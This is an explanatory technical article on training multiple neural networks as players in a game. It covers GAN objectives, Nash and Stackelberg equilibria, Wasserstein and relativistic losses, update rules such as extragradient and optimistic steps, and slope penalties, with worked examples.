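# Adversarial and cooperative training of AI components, and how it fails

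## What it means to train several networks as players in a game

Most machine-learning systems learn by lowering a single number, the loss, which measures the error in their outputs. Others consist of two or more learned components, each with its own role and its own loss or reward, that train against each other, with each other, or both. The best-known example is the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random noise into samples, usually images, while a discriminator learns to tell those samples from real ones. Other designs pair a component that writes problems with one that solves them, or have two components debate before a judge.

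Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, so each component is called a player. One network can act as two players by using the same weights for each role in turn. Designers use this setup because training with a good opponent or partner can produce behavior that nobody knows how to specify with a fixed loss. The risk is dominance, in which one component wins almost every round or does almost all the work and the others stop contributing.

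### One loss, then several

A neural network has adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. Training repeats one step many times. It works out the gradient ∇L(θ), the direction in which the loss L rises fastest, and moves a little the opposite way:

θ ← θ − α∇L(θ)

In gradient descent, the learning rate α sets the size of each step. *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (Letcher, 2020) lists mild conditions under which gradient descent must settle at a critical point, where the gradient is zero. Roughly, the loss must be smooth and grow without limit as the parameters do, and the steps must be small enough. The loss also falls as it does so, so a plot of the loss shows how training is going.

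Now take two components with parameters θ₁ and θ₂, and losses L₁(θ₁, θ₂) and L₂(θ₁, θ₂) that each depend on both sets of parameters. Component 1 can change only θ₁. It still takes steps to reduce L₁ at the current value of θ₂, but L₁ as a function of θ₁ changes every time component 2 updates θ₂.

*Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) explains that when networks train as players in a game, there is generally no overall loss that their combined updates reduce. Its smallest example has L₁ = xy and L₂ = −xy, where the first player controls the number x and the second controls y. The players' gradients are y and −x. If these were the two slopes of a single function, differentiating the first by y and the second by x would give the same answer. The answers are 1 and −1, so there is no single function that the two steps lower together. Under small simultaneous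 steps, the pair (x, y) circles the origin.

A falling loss is therefore weak evidence of progress. In *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) trained three standard kinds of GAN on two image collections, handwritten digits and celebrity faces, for 200,000 generator steps each. Then they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for 10,000 more steps. In all six runs, the generator's loss fell quickly while its pictures became much worse. Presumably the generator was exploiting errors in the fixed discriminator that further training of the discriminator would have corrected.

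It is just as easy to mistake a flat win rate for a lack of progress. Two chess programs that improve at the same pace keep splitting their games evenly, so a win rate that stays at 50% is consistent with rapid progress or none. Without a single objective, training has no built-in measure of progress. Researchers use outside scores for GANs, but Letcher and colleagues consider even these no substitute for looking at the samples.

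### Kinds of game and kinds of equilibrium

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, rates how the players' payoffs relate as the most consequential choice in specifying a system with several learners. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Constant-sum games, whose payoffs add to a fixed number, have the same equilibria, because subtracting a constant from one player's payoff doesn't change that player's preferences. In a common-reward game, every player receives the same reward.

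A game that is neither purely competitive nor purely cooperative is called mixed, or general-sum. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes one. The prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers "yes", and the verifier earns reward for answering correctly. Their rewards align when the right answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no".

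(With three or more players "zero-sum" means very little. Letcher and colleagues point out that any game becomes zero-sum once someone adds a dummy player who loses whatever the rest gain.)

An equilibrium is a candidate for where training might come to rest. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. For two players in a zero-sum game, let the first choose x to make a payoff f(x, y) small and the second choose y to make it large. The pair (a, b) is a Nash equilibrium when

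f(a, y) ≤ f(a, b) ≤ f(x, b) for every x and every y.

This definition doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect and get 1 each.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the players move in order. The leader commits first, taking into account the follower's best reply. If the minimiser leads, it minimises φ(x), the largest value of f(x, y) over all y. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argue that this describes GANs better than a Nash equilibrium does, because the standard formulation fixes a generator first and then looks for the discriminator that best distinguishes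 its output from real data. Usage is not settled, however, and Anil and colleagues give the GAN as an example of a Nash equilibrium.

### Matching pennies

The smallest game in which the order matters is matching pennies. Two players, Even and Odd, each show one side of a coin. Even wins 1 from Odd if the sides match and pays 1 if they differ. Even's payoffs are:

| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
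|---|---|---|
| **Even shows heads** | +1 | −1 |
| **Even shows tails** | −1 | +1 |

Suppose first that each player must pick one side of the coin, which is called a pure strategy. If one player commits first and the other sees the choice, the second player wins. When Even commits first, Odd shows the other side and Even gets −1. When Odd commits first, Even copies the choice and gets +1. There is no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, because in each of the four cells the loser would gain by turning its coin over. If the loser does so each time, play cycles through all four cells.

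Now let the players randomise, which makes their strategies mixed. Even shows heads with probability p, and Odd does so with probability q. Weighting the four cells by their probabilities gives Even an average payoff of

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) − p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

If Even commits first, Odd learns p but not how the coin will land. Odd's best reply lowers Even's average payoff to −|2p − 1|, so Even chooses p = ½, which makes it 0. If Odd commits first, Even can get an average of |2q − 1|, so Odd chooses q = ½. The average is again 0, so moving second no longer gives an advantage.

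In 1928, John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which shows that the same holds for every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. If players can randomise their moves, the highest average payoff the maximiser can guarantee when it commits to its probabilities first equals the lowest the minimiser can hold it to when the minimiser commits first. This shared number is called the value of the game. Without the theorem, we know only that moving second never hurts. The theorem relies on the average payoff being linear in each player's probabilities. Later versions also allow payoffs that are convex (bowl-shaped) in the minimiser's choice and concave (dome-shaped) in the maximiser's, with both players choosing from suitable convex sets.

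Garrido-Merchán uses matching pennies to warn that a learner that can only play pure strategies, such as one that always takes its top-rated action, cannot represent a fifty-fifty mix. It cycles through the game's four cells for as long as training lasts. Its learning curve can still look flat, which an engineer may easily mistake for convergence.

### Why the theorem does not cover neural networks

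A network's strategy in training is its parameters, and its loss is generally not convex or concave in them. The same problem can arise in the pennies game. Suppose Even's probability is given by the S-shaped logistic function of a parameter u, and Odd's by the same function of a parameter v. The average payoff becomes tanh(u/2) · tanh(v/2). For a fixed v other than zero, this is an S-curve in u that bends one way to the left of zero and the other way to the right, whereas the payoff was a straight line in p. The equilibrium survives at u = v = 0 because each probability strictly between 0 and 1 still corresponds to exactly one parameter value, which isn't guaranteed in a large network.

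Jin and colleagues show that even a payoff as simple as f(x, y) = sin(x + y) has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. For any x, some y raises the payoff to 1, and for any y, some x lowers it to −1, so no pair is best for both players, and whoever moves second again wins.

Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that a GAN can also lack a Nash equilibrium. In their example, the data follow a bell curve wider than any the generator can produce, and several standard GAN objectives then have no equilibrium. They also describe a case in which the data are too narrow instead, and some of these objectives do have an equilibrium, so the outcome depends on how the data and the generator are mismatched. *STAY-ON-the-Ridge* (2022), a paper on min-max algorithms, classifies deciding whether an equilibrium exists as NP-hard, so no fast general method is known for checking in advance.

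A weaker goal is to find a point where neither player can gain much by a small step. With one loss this is manageable, because the number of gradient evaluations grows at most as 1/ε², where ε is the improvement one is willing to forgo. With two opposed losses, *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that the task is PPAD-hard, which means it is at least as hard as computing Nash equilibria in general. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) then proves, without unproven assumptions about complexity, that every algorithm needs a number of evaluations exponential in the number of parameters on some problems, even with unlimited computation between evaluations.

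Letcher constructs a two-player game in which both losses grow without limit as the parameters do. A single loss of that kind always has a minimum, but the only critical point in this game is a maximum for both players. Every algorithm must therefore diverge, cycle forever or stop at a point that is not a sensible solution.

These are worst cases that mathematicians constructed to be difficult. GANs do train, and Letcher leaves open whether games of practical interest behave this badly. The results rule out an update rule with a guarantee that holds for every pair of losses. A designer can still gain some safety by making one player's problem easy. Bernasconi and colleagues note that if the second player's payoff is concave in its own parameters, the number of evaluations needed to find a local solution is polynomial again.

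### The designs, and what dominance looks like in each

Several designs rely on reinforcement learning, in which a system takes actions in an environment and learns to collect more reward. The reward is a number that measures how good an action was in a given situation. A policy is the rule the system uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the goal as maximizing the expected sum of rewards.

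| Design | Components | What earns each one its reward | What dominance would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | Generator, discriminator | Discriminator: telling real samples from generated ones. Generator: samples that pass for real | The discriminator is always right and gives the generator no usable direction, or the generator fools a weak discriminator with a few kinds of sample |
| Discriminator as a training signal for another model | An image or language model, discriminator | The model: outputs that the discriminator scores highly. Discriminator: telling them from real examples | The discriminator rejects everything, or the model raises its score through the discriminator's errors |
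| Self-play on problems | Proposer, solver (often the same weights) | Solver: correct answers. Proposer: tasks of a useful difficulty | The solver fails every task or solves every task, so neither role learns |
| Prover and verifier | Prover, verifier | Verifier: the right answer. Prover: a verifier that gives the answer the prover argues for | The verifier ignores the prover, or accepts whatever it sends |
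| Debate | Answerer and critic, or two debaters; a judge | Debaters: the judge's verdict. A judge that also trains: correct verdicts | One side wins whether or not it is right |
| Team | Several policies | One reward, the same for all | One member does the task and the rest are lazy agents, which receive the reward and contribute little |
| Mixture of experts | Router, experts | Usually one loss for the whole model, often with an added term for balance | Routing collapse: a few experts receive nearly all inputs and the rest go unused |

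In the competitive designs, dominance tends to show up as a lopsided score. In the last two designs, it can go unnoticed because a team's reward or a model's loss may look good even when most members are idle. An even score can also be misleading. Farnia and Ozdaglar note that if a generator reproduces the data exactly, the discriminator at equilibrium gives the same output for every input. A discriminator that does no better than chance is therefore consistent with either a perfect generator or a broken discriminator.

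Dominance can also be stable. Anil and colleagues show that a verifier which ignores its prover can be part of a Nash equilibrium. The prover gains nothing by sending better messages while the verifier ignores them all, and the verifier gains nothing by reading messages that carry no information. Neither player improves by changing its strategy alone, so more training doesn't by itself lead them out of this state.

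### Terms that sound alike

"Adversarial training" most often means a method for making one network robust, which is narrower than training components against each other. As Jin and colleagues describe it, one player picks a classifier and the other adds noise to its inputs to make it fail. The adversary is usually a new search for a damaging change to each input, with no parameters that persist from one example to the next. This method is a separate subject from the designs in the table.

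In mode collapse, a generator produces only some of the kinds of example in the data, such as three of the ten digits. This can happen while the generator is beating its discriminator, because once it has found one image the discriminator always accepts, making others would not lower its loss. Model collapse, despite the similar name, happens over successive generations of models. Each new model trains mainly on the output of the one before it, and variety declines with or without an opponent.

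## Writing the objective for a generator and a discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN and compared its two networks to counterfeiters and police. Let G(z) be the sample that the generator makes from noise z, and let D(x) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a sample x is real. Both networks play for one number:

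min over G, max over D of V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is the average over real samples in the first term and over noise in the second. The logarithms are natural. Neither term can exceed zero. A discriminator that is always right and certain gets V = 0, and one that outputs ½ for every input gets V = −log 4, about −1.386.

The generator has no direct access to the data and learns only through the discriminator, D. A good objective therefore has to give the generator a useful gradient even when D correctly identifies every generated sample as fake.

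### What the best discriminator measures

Write p for the distribution of the data and q for the distribution of the generator's samples. Then

V = ∫ [p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x))] dx.

If D has unlimited capacity, it can take any value at each x without regard to its values elsewhere, so it can maximise the bracket one point at a time. The derivative of a log y + b log(1 − y) is a/y − b/(1 − y), which is zero at y = a/(a + b). The best discriminator against a given generator is therefore

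D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

Where real and generated samples are equally common, D* is ½. Rearranging gives D*/(1 − D*) = p/q, so a well-trained discriminator estimates how much too rarely or too often the generator produces each kind of sample. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) remarks that this makes the discriminator as much a teacher as an adversary, because it gives the generator that estimate.

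To see what the generator minimises when it faces D*, we need two measures of the difference between distributions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over samples from p. It is zero only if p and q are the same, and it depends on the order of its arguments. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each distribution with their midpoint m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

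It is symmetric and runs from 0 to log 2. Since D* = p/(2m), log D* equals log(p/m) − log 2, and in the same way log(1 − D*) equals log(q/m) − log 2. Averaging the first over p and the second over q gives

V(D*, G) = −log 4 + 2·JSD(p, q).

The lowest possible value is −log 4, and the generator reaches it only by reproducing the data distribution exactly.

Suppose the data are half A and half B, and the generator makes only A. Then D*(A) = 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 1/3 and D*(B) = 0.5/(0.5 + 0) = 1. The value is

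½ log(1/3) + ½ log 1 + log(2/3) ≈ −0.955,

which is 0.431 above the minimum, so the JSD is about 0.216 nats (the unit that natural logarithms give). This is a small mode collapse, and the objective does register it. It also offers a way out. If the generator moves just 1% of its probability from A to B, the value drops to −1.000.

Goodfellow and colleagues use this to prove convergence. V is convex in q, so q converges to p if D reaches its optimum before every generator step and each step is small enough and improves q directly. Real generators do not adjust q directly, and most problems with this objective come from that or from the discriminator being too good.

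### Saturating and non-saturating losses

Early in training, the generator's samples are poor and the discriminator confidently rejects them. How much the generator can still learn depends on the slope of its loss. A discriminator usually computes an unrestricted score s, called the logit, and converts it to a probability with the logistic function, D = σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The original generator loss is log(1 − D), whose derivative with respect to s is −D. At D = 0.01, the gradient has magnitude 0.01, so the loss is said to saturate, and the generator learns almost nothing from the samples that most need to change.

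Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recommended that the generator minimise −log D instead, which is called the non-saturating loss. Its derivative with respect to the discriminator's logit is −(1 − D), which has size 0.99 at D = 0.01. This loss and the original, log(1 − D), have equal gradients at D = ½. Above ½, the non-saturating loss has the smaller gradient, which shrinks as the discriminator rates a sample more likely to be real.

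With this change, the two losses no longer add to zero, so no single value function describes the game. Goodfellow's tutorial gives only one reason for the change, which is that each player should have a strong gradient when it is losing. The two versions share a name, which has caused confusion. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (Fedus, Rosca and colleagues, 2017) objects that many criticisms of the "standard GAN" apply only to the original loss, although most implementations use the modified one.

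Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, worked out what −log D minimises. If the discriminator is optimal before each step, the generator follows the gradient of

KL(q‖p) − 2·JSD(p, q).

The two terms combine into 2·KL(m‖p), which is never negative and is zero only when q = p. The target is therefore still the right one, although Arjovsky and Bottou saw a fault in the minus sign because it seems to push the distributions apart. The minus sign does change the penalties for different mistakes. In the example with A and B, a generator that drops B receives a penalty of 0.262, while one that puts any probability on some C that never occurs in the data receives an infinite penalty. Arjovsky and Bottou use this imbalance to explain why GANs make good-looking samples but leave out parts of the data.

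### When real and generated samples do not overlap

In the example so far, p and q have shared an outcome. Now suppose all the data is at the point 0 on a line and all the generator's samples are at t. For any t other than zero, D* is 1 at 0 and 0 at t, so V = 0 and the JSD is log 2, however far t is from 0. Moving the samples closer to the data therefore doesn't improve the generator's objective until they land exactly on it.

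Arjovsky and Bottou argue that image generators are in much the same position. A generator with fewer noise inputs than there are pixels can produce only images on a thin sheet within the space of possible images, and real images also seem to lie on thin sheets. Two such sheets almost never coincide over any stretch, so a perfect discriminator exists, and its output is constant around nearly every sample. To test this, they trained a convolutional GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator reached full accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even against the good samples from the longest run. Under the original loss, the generator's gradient shrank as the discriminator trained, by five orders of magnitude after 4,000 steps in what they call the best case. Under the −log D loss, the gradient became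 noisy, and it also grew unless the GAN had already converged. Updating the generator with this gradient made the samples markedly worse in every case.

Those failures come from training the discriminator far ahead of a frozen generator. Fedus and colleagues tested a case that should be hopeless in theory, with the data on one line and the generator's samples on a parallel one. An ordinary non-saturating GAN still learned to fit the data with five discriminator updates per generator step. The fit was weaker in higher dimensions and also got worse with 100 discriminator updates per step.

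Training can work even when the discriminator separates real from generated samples almost perfectly, because the gradient that reaches a sample is the slope of the loss in s, discussed above, multiplied by the slope of s in the sample. Suppose the real and generated data follow bell curves of unit width centred at 0 and t. Far out among the generated samples, D* is almost exactly 0 and looks flat, but s = log(p/q) = t²/2 − tx has the same slope everywhere. The non-saturating loss uses that slope, while the original loss discards most of it. With two point masses, log(p/q) is infinite and has no useful slope, but a network trained for only a few steps has finite scores that vary between the two points, so it can still give the generator a gradient. The JSD describes where an ideal game would end, but it is a poor guide to whether training can get there.

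### Wasserstein GANs

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, replaced the measure of distance instead. The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to rearrange one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it goes. For the two point masses it is simply t (taking t as positive), so it falls steadily as the generator approaches. (Anyone checking their figures should know that their formula for the JSD leaves out the two halves, although the log 2 they report is the value with them.)

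Searching over all ways of moving probability is impractical, but a duality theorem gives the same number as a contest:

W(p, q) = max over f of E[f(real)] − E[f(generated)],

where f may be any function whose slope never exceeds 1. The discriminator plays f. Its output is now a score rather than a probability, which is why these papers call it a critic. For the point masses, f(x) = −x attains the maximum, since f(0) − f(t) = t. The generator tries to raise the score of its samples, and this f pushes them towards 0 with a gradient of size 1, however far away they are. Without the limit on slope, the discriminator could make the gap in scores as large as it liked, and the gap would no longer measure anything.

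In practice, a strong discriminator should no longer be a danger. Arjovsky and colleagues say one can and should train it to its optimum, and that doing so makes mode collapse impossible. They reason that collapse helps the generator only if the discriminator is fixed, since one that keeps being updated would lower its score wherever the samples concentrated. This argument requires an optimal discriminator, which actual training only approximates.

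Arjovsky and colleagues enforced the slope limit by clipping every weight of the discriminator to a small range, such as −0.01 to 0.01, after each update. They called this "a clearly terrible way" to do it. With a wide range, the weights take a long time to reach their limits, and with a narrow one, gradients can vanish in a deep network.

In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) found that clipping also pushed weights to the two ends of the allowed range, and that the discriminators learned very simple functions that missed much of the shape of the data. In 12-layer networks, gradients grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer at all three clipping ranges they tried. They replaced clipping with a gradient penalty, an added loss that discourages slopes other than 1.

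The penalty has drawbacks. The training recipe uses five discriminator steps for each generator step. The penalty also treats each input separately, which rules out batch normalisation in the discriminator, a common stabiliser that makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, training took more wall-clock time than with a conventional GAN and reached a comparable score.

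The penalised Wasserstein objective worked with a wider range of architectures than the standard GAN objective. Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 network designs at random and trained each with both objectives. For 147 of them, only the penalised Wasserstein version passed a moderate threshold of image quality, and the standard GAN was never the only one to pass. They chose the set to show their method's strengths and don't present it as representative. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the Wasserstein distance, since Fedus and colleagues found that the same penalty improved non-saturating GANs.

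### Scoring a fake against a real sample

In the losses of the original GAN, the discriminator judges each sample alone. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, objected that this ignores something the discriminator ought to know, which is that half of what it sees is fake. If every sample in a batch looks convincing, it should answer ½ throughout, yet an ordinary discriminator can call them all real. The proposed alternative takes a real sample x and a fake y and compares their scores:

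- discriminator loss: −log σ(s(x) − s(y))
- generator loss: −log σ(s(y) − s(x))

The quantity σ(s(x) − s(y)) estimates the probability that a real sample x is more realistic than a generated sample y. Suppose both have a score of 5. Under the ordinary non-saturating loss, D(y) is 0.993 and the generator's gradient with respect to the score is only 0.007. Under the paired loss the gradient is 0.5, because the two scores are equal. A Wasserstein GAN also uses the difference between real and fake scores, but without the logistic function, so it needs the limit on slope.

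*Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (Sun, Fang and Schwing, 2020) gives a different reason to prefer pairs, based on the difference between adjusting q and moving samples. In the example with A and B, the generator escaped by shifting 1% of its probability from A to B. A generator that has produced two particular samples can't do that, because it has to move one of them from A to B through the space in between, where there are no data.

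Let the real data be two points and the generator's output two more. With an ideal discriminator, each loss takes only these values:

| Where the two fakes are | Original loss V | Pairing loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is on a real point | 0 | 0 |
| Both are on the same real point | −0.955 | −0.347 |
| One is on a real point, the other on neither | −0.693 | −0.347 |
| One is on each real point | −1.386 | −0.693 |

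(Sun and colleagues report half these values for the original loss because they average over real and fake samples together.) The generator can get from the second row to the last only by passing through the third. Under the original loss, the value rises from −0.955 to −0.693 along this path before it falls, so the collapsed state is a local minimum. Under the pairing loss, the value stays level and then falls.

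For n distinct real points, the original loss has nⁿ − n! of these bad minima, one for each way of placing all the fakes on real points with at least two sharing. That is 21 for three points and nearly ten billion for ten. The proof also covers several other losses that score samples separately. The pairing loss has no such minima. Under this loss, the discriminator tries to score every real point above its paired fake. If the fake paired with x₂ sits on x₁, the discriminator must score x₂ above x₁, which is easy. It fails only when these requirements form a closed loop, as when x₁ must score above x₂ and x₂ above x₁, or when a fake sits on its own partner. Each pair in a loop lowers the loss by the same amount, and all other pairs contribute nothing. The generator can therefore move any fake outside a loop onto its own partner without raising the loss along the way, which creates a new loop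 and lowers the loss.

This argument fixes which real point each fake is paired with, but Jolicoeur-Martineau's training procedure draws new real and fake samples at each step. On average, that amounts to comparing every fake with every real point. For two points, this gives −0.347 for the collapsed state, −0.173 for the one in between and −0.693 for the correct one. The state in between has the highest value, so the barrier returns. The theorem therefore does not establish that the usual training procedure is free of traps, and the case for pairing has to rely on experiments.

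The experiments are somewhat encouraging. Sun and colleagues trained small networks on two clusters centred at 0 and 4. With the original discriminator loss and a non-saturating generator, the fakes gathered near 0, and by step 2,800 the discriminator's output had settled at about 1/3 there and 1 at the other cluster, as in the example with A and B. Its averaged loss was about 0.48, half of 0.955. The paired version also got stuck but escaped in 800 steps, about three times faster.

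On CIFAR-10, pairing improved the Fréchet inception distance, which compares features of generated and real images and is better when lower, from 49.1 to 33.8. With spectral normalisation, another way of limiting the discriminator's slope, the gap narrowed to 28.1 against 27.2. It widened again in some narrow networks, reaching 45.2 against 31.3 in one. On STL-10, a second image collection, pairing without normalisation did slightly worse. Pairing looks like a useful default, most valuable where little else constrains the discriminator. However, *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) proves that training on the paired objective can fail to converge without a gradient penalty.

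### What an ideal discriminator leaves out

Every guarantee above relies on an opponent that no one trains in practice.

| Objective | What the guarantee assumes | How practice differs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | D reaches p/(p + q) before each generator step, and the generator adjusts q directly | D takes a few steps on a finite sample, and the generator adjusts shared weights |
| Non-saturating | The same ideal D, with p and q overlapping | Images may hardly overlap, and small errors in D can make the gradient very noisy |
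| Wasserstein | D finds the best of all functions with slope at most 1 | One network covers only some of those functions, and clipping or a penalty enforces the limit imperfectly |
| Pairing | D can give any scores it likes, pairs stay fixed, and each fake can move freely | Pairs change, and moving one fake moves others |

The problem on the generator's side is that all its samples depend on the same weights. A change that improves one sample alters the rest, and the convexity in q does not carry over to the weights. Sun and colleagues extend their result to networks by assuming the generator has enough capacity to follow any path its samples might take. They add that a downhill path can exist even if no training algorithm finds it.

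Unlimited capacity would be undesirable in a discriminator even if it were practical. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that training the discriminator to completion on a finite dataset would overfit. As the table of two real points shows, an ideal discriminator rewards a generated sample only for matching a real point exactly, not for landing near one, so the best a generator can do is copy the training set. A GAN can produce new faces only because its discriminator can't separate a new, plausible face from the faces in its data.

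## Choosing how the two networks update

Training can fail even when the objective has the right equilibrium, because the networks' gradient steps may never reach it. The update rule determines when each network is updated, how large its steps are and which gradients it uses. Small enough steps on a single loss converge under mild conditions, but with two opposed losses, the same gradients can lead to convergence, endless circling or divergence, depending on the update rule.

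### One game under three rules

In the earlier example, f(x, y) = xy, one player changes x to lower f and the other changes y to raise it, both using a step of 0.1. The only equilibrium is the origin.

If the players move simultaneously, each responds to the other's old value:

x ← x − 0.1y, y ← y + 0.1x

Squaring the two new values and adding them gives 1.01(x² + y²), because the cross terms cancel. The distance from equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of √1.01 at each step, and by 1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64 over 100 steps. The path is a slow outward spiral, though it looks like a circle. Smaller steps only slow the drift. After 1,000 steps of size 0.01, the distance has still grown by 5%.

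If the players alternate, y's update uses the new value of x. The quantity x² + y² − 0.1xy then stays constant, so the pair moves around a slightly flattened circle about once every 63 steps and gets no closer to the centre. Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, prove that alternating updates converge faster than simultaneous ones when the payoff is strongly convex for one player and strongly concave for the other. Neither rule converges on a game like xy, which has no such curvature.

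The extragradient method looks ahead before it moves. Each player takes a trial step, reads the gradient there, goes back and makes the real move with that gradient. Substituting the trial values x − 0.1y and y + 0.1x gives

x ← 0.99x − 0.1y, y ← 0.99y + 0.1x

The squared distance is now multiplied by 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901 at each step, so after 100 steps the distance is 0.61 of its starting value. An ordinary step follows the tangent to the circle and lands just outside it. The trial point is further round, so the gradient there points slightly inwards.

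### Using the last gradient or the last move

Looking ahead costs a second gradient evaluation at every step. Optimistic updates avoid this by using the previous gradient to guess the next one. With g for the gradient and η for the step size, *Interaction Matters* (2018) gives the rule for the minimising player as

x_{t+1} = x_t − 2ηg_t + ηg_{t−1}

and the maximising player uses the opposite signs. The rule assumes that the gradient will change by as much as it did last time. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proves that on bilinear games (those like xy, linear in each player's choice) the final values get close to equilibrium, where plain gradient steps diverge. *Interaction Matters* strengthens this to exponential convergence.

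Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous move to the current one, speeds up minimising a single loss. In a game where the updates circle the equilibrium, the previous move points further outwards than the current gradient does, so momentum carries the players further from it. Shugart, Wang and Altschuler (2026) note in *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization* that no positive β makes simultaneous updates converge for the objective xy.

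A negative β subtracts part of the last move instead. *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues, 2018) proposed this and found that it helped with alternating updates, both in a toy game and in GANs with the saturating loss. Shugart and colleagues later settled whether it worked beyond bilinear and strongly curved games, proving that alternating updates with β = −½ converge for every smooth convex-concave payoff. The updates must alternate, because negative momentum with simultaneous updates still diverges on the payoff xy at every setting.

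Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, found a stranger remedy that needs neither memory nor a trial point. At odd steps x moves normally and y moves the wrong way. At even steps they swap:

x ← x − 0.1y, y ← y − 0.1x, then x ← x + 0.1y, y ← y + 0.1x

Each pair of steps multiplies both numbers by exactly 0.99. Shugart and Altschuler prove that plain gradient steps can converge on bilinear games only if the step sizes vary over time, differ between the players and are sometimes negative. The schedule above fails once the gradients are nonlinear, but they give a randomised one for general convex-concave games. This work explains well what it takes to stop the circling, but the method has not yet been tested on large networks.

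| Rule on f = xy with step 0.1 | Distance after 100 steps, from a start at 1 | Gradient evaluations per player |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.64 | 100 |
| Alternating | about 1 | 100 |
| Alternating, momentum −0.5 | about 0.86 | 100 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 | 200 |
| Optimistic | 0.61 | 100 |
| Paired positive and negative steps | 0.61 | 100 |

On this evidence, optimistic updates seem to offer the best trade-off, but the guarantees for all these rules depend on payoffs that are convex-concave or close to it. Practitioners have chosen a simpler approach. Huang and colleagues turn off momentum by setting β₁ = 0 in Adam, a standard optimiser that scales each parameter's step by its recent gradients. They accept that negative momentum can help but did not want another sensitive setting to tune. They report that training StyleGAN, a widely used family of image GANs, often fails with momentum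 or too high a learning rate.

### The Dirac-GAN

The game xy might seem too artificial to matter for GANs. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, built a GAN with two parameters that behaves in almost the same way. All the data sit at 0. The generator always outputs the number θ, and the discriminator gives an input x the score ψx, where a higher score means "more likely real". (The name comes from the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on one point.) With the original GAN loss and very small steps, the parameters change at the rates

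θ: ψ·σ(ψθ), ψ: −θ·σ(ψθ)

where σ is the logistic function.

Suppose the generator starts to the right of the data. The discriminator learns a downward slope, which gives points further left a higher score, so the generator moves left. The slope keeps getting steeper while θ is positive, so it is steepest when the generator reaches the data, and the generator overshoots. The slope then reverses, and the same thing happens from the other side. The two rates keep θ² + ψ² exactly constant, so the pair circles forever.

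Near equilibrium, both σ terms are about ½, the slope f′(0) of the logistic loss f(t) = −log(1 + e⁻ᵗ), so the rates become ψ/2 and −θ/2. The solutions of this linear system are built from terms e^(λt), where the λ are the eigenvalues of its coefficient matrix. A negative real part means the solutions decay towards equilibrium, and a nonzero imaginary part means they rotate around it. Here the eigenvalues are ±i/2, so the solutions rotate without decaying.

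Finite steps add the effects seen with xy. Simultaneous updates spiral outwards at every learning rate, and in the experiments of Mescheder and colleagues, alternating updates settled into stable cycles. They also found that the non-saturating loss makes the idealised small-step system converge, but extremely slowly. By a rough calculation, a pair starting at a distance of 1 needs about 800 units of time to get ten times closer, and about 80,000 more to get ten times closer again. One unit is ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

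Real generators have millions of parameters, but their training can circle for the same reason. Once the generator matches the data, nothing in the loss pushes the discriminator's slope back to zero. If images lie on a thin sheet in the space of possible images, the discriminator can keep a steep slope at right angles to the sheet, because there is no data there to correct it, and that slope pushes good samples off the sheet. When data and samples spread smoothly through the whole space, plain GAN training converges near equilibrium under suitable assumptions. Mescheder and colleagues concluded that the thinness of the data makes training unstable.

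### Penalising the discriminator's slope

If the trouble is a slope that nothing flattens, an obvious remedy is to charge the discriminator for it. The R1 penalty adds to the discriminator's loss

R1 = (γ/2) · (average over real samples of ‖∇s(x)‖²)

where ∇s(x) is the slope of its score with respect to the input and γ sets the strength. R2 is the same quantity averaged over generated samples. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is ψ everywhere, so both penalties equal γψ²/2 and add −γψ to the discriminator's rate of change. This acts like friction. The eigenvalues become

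λ = −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − ¼)

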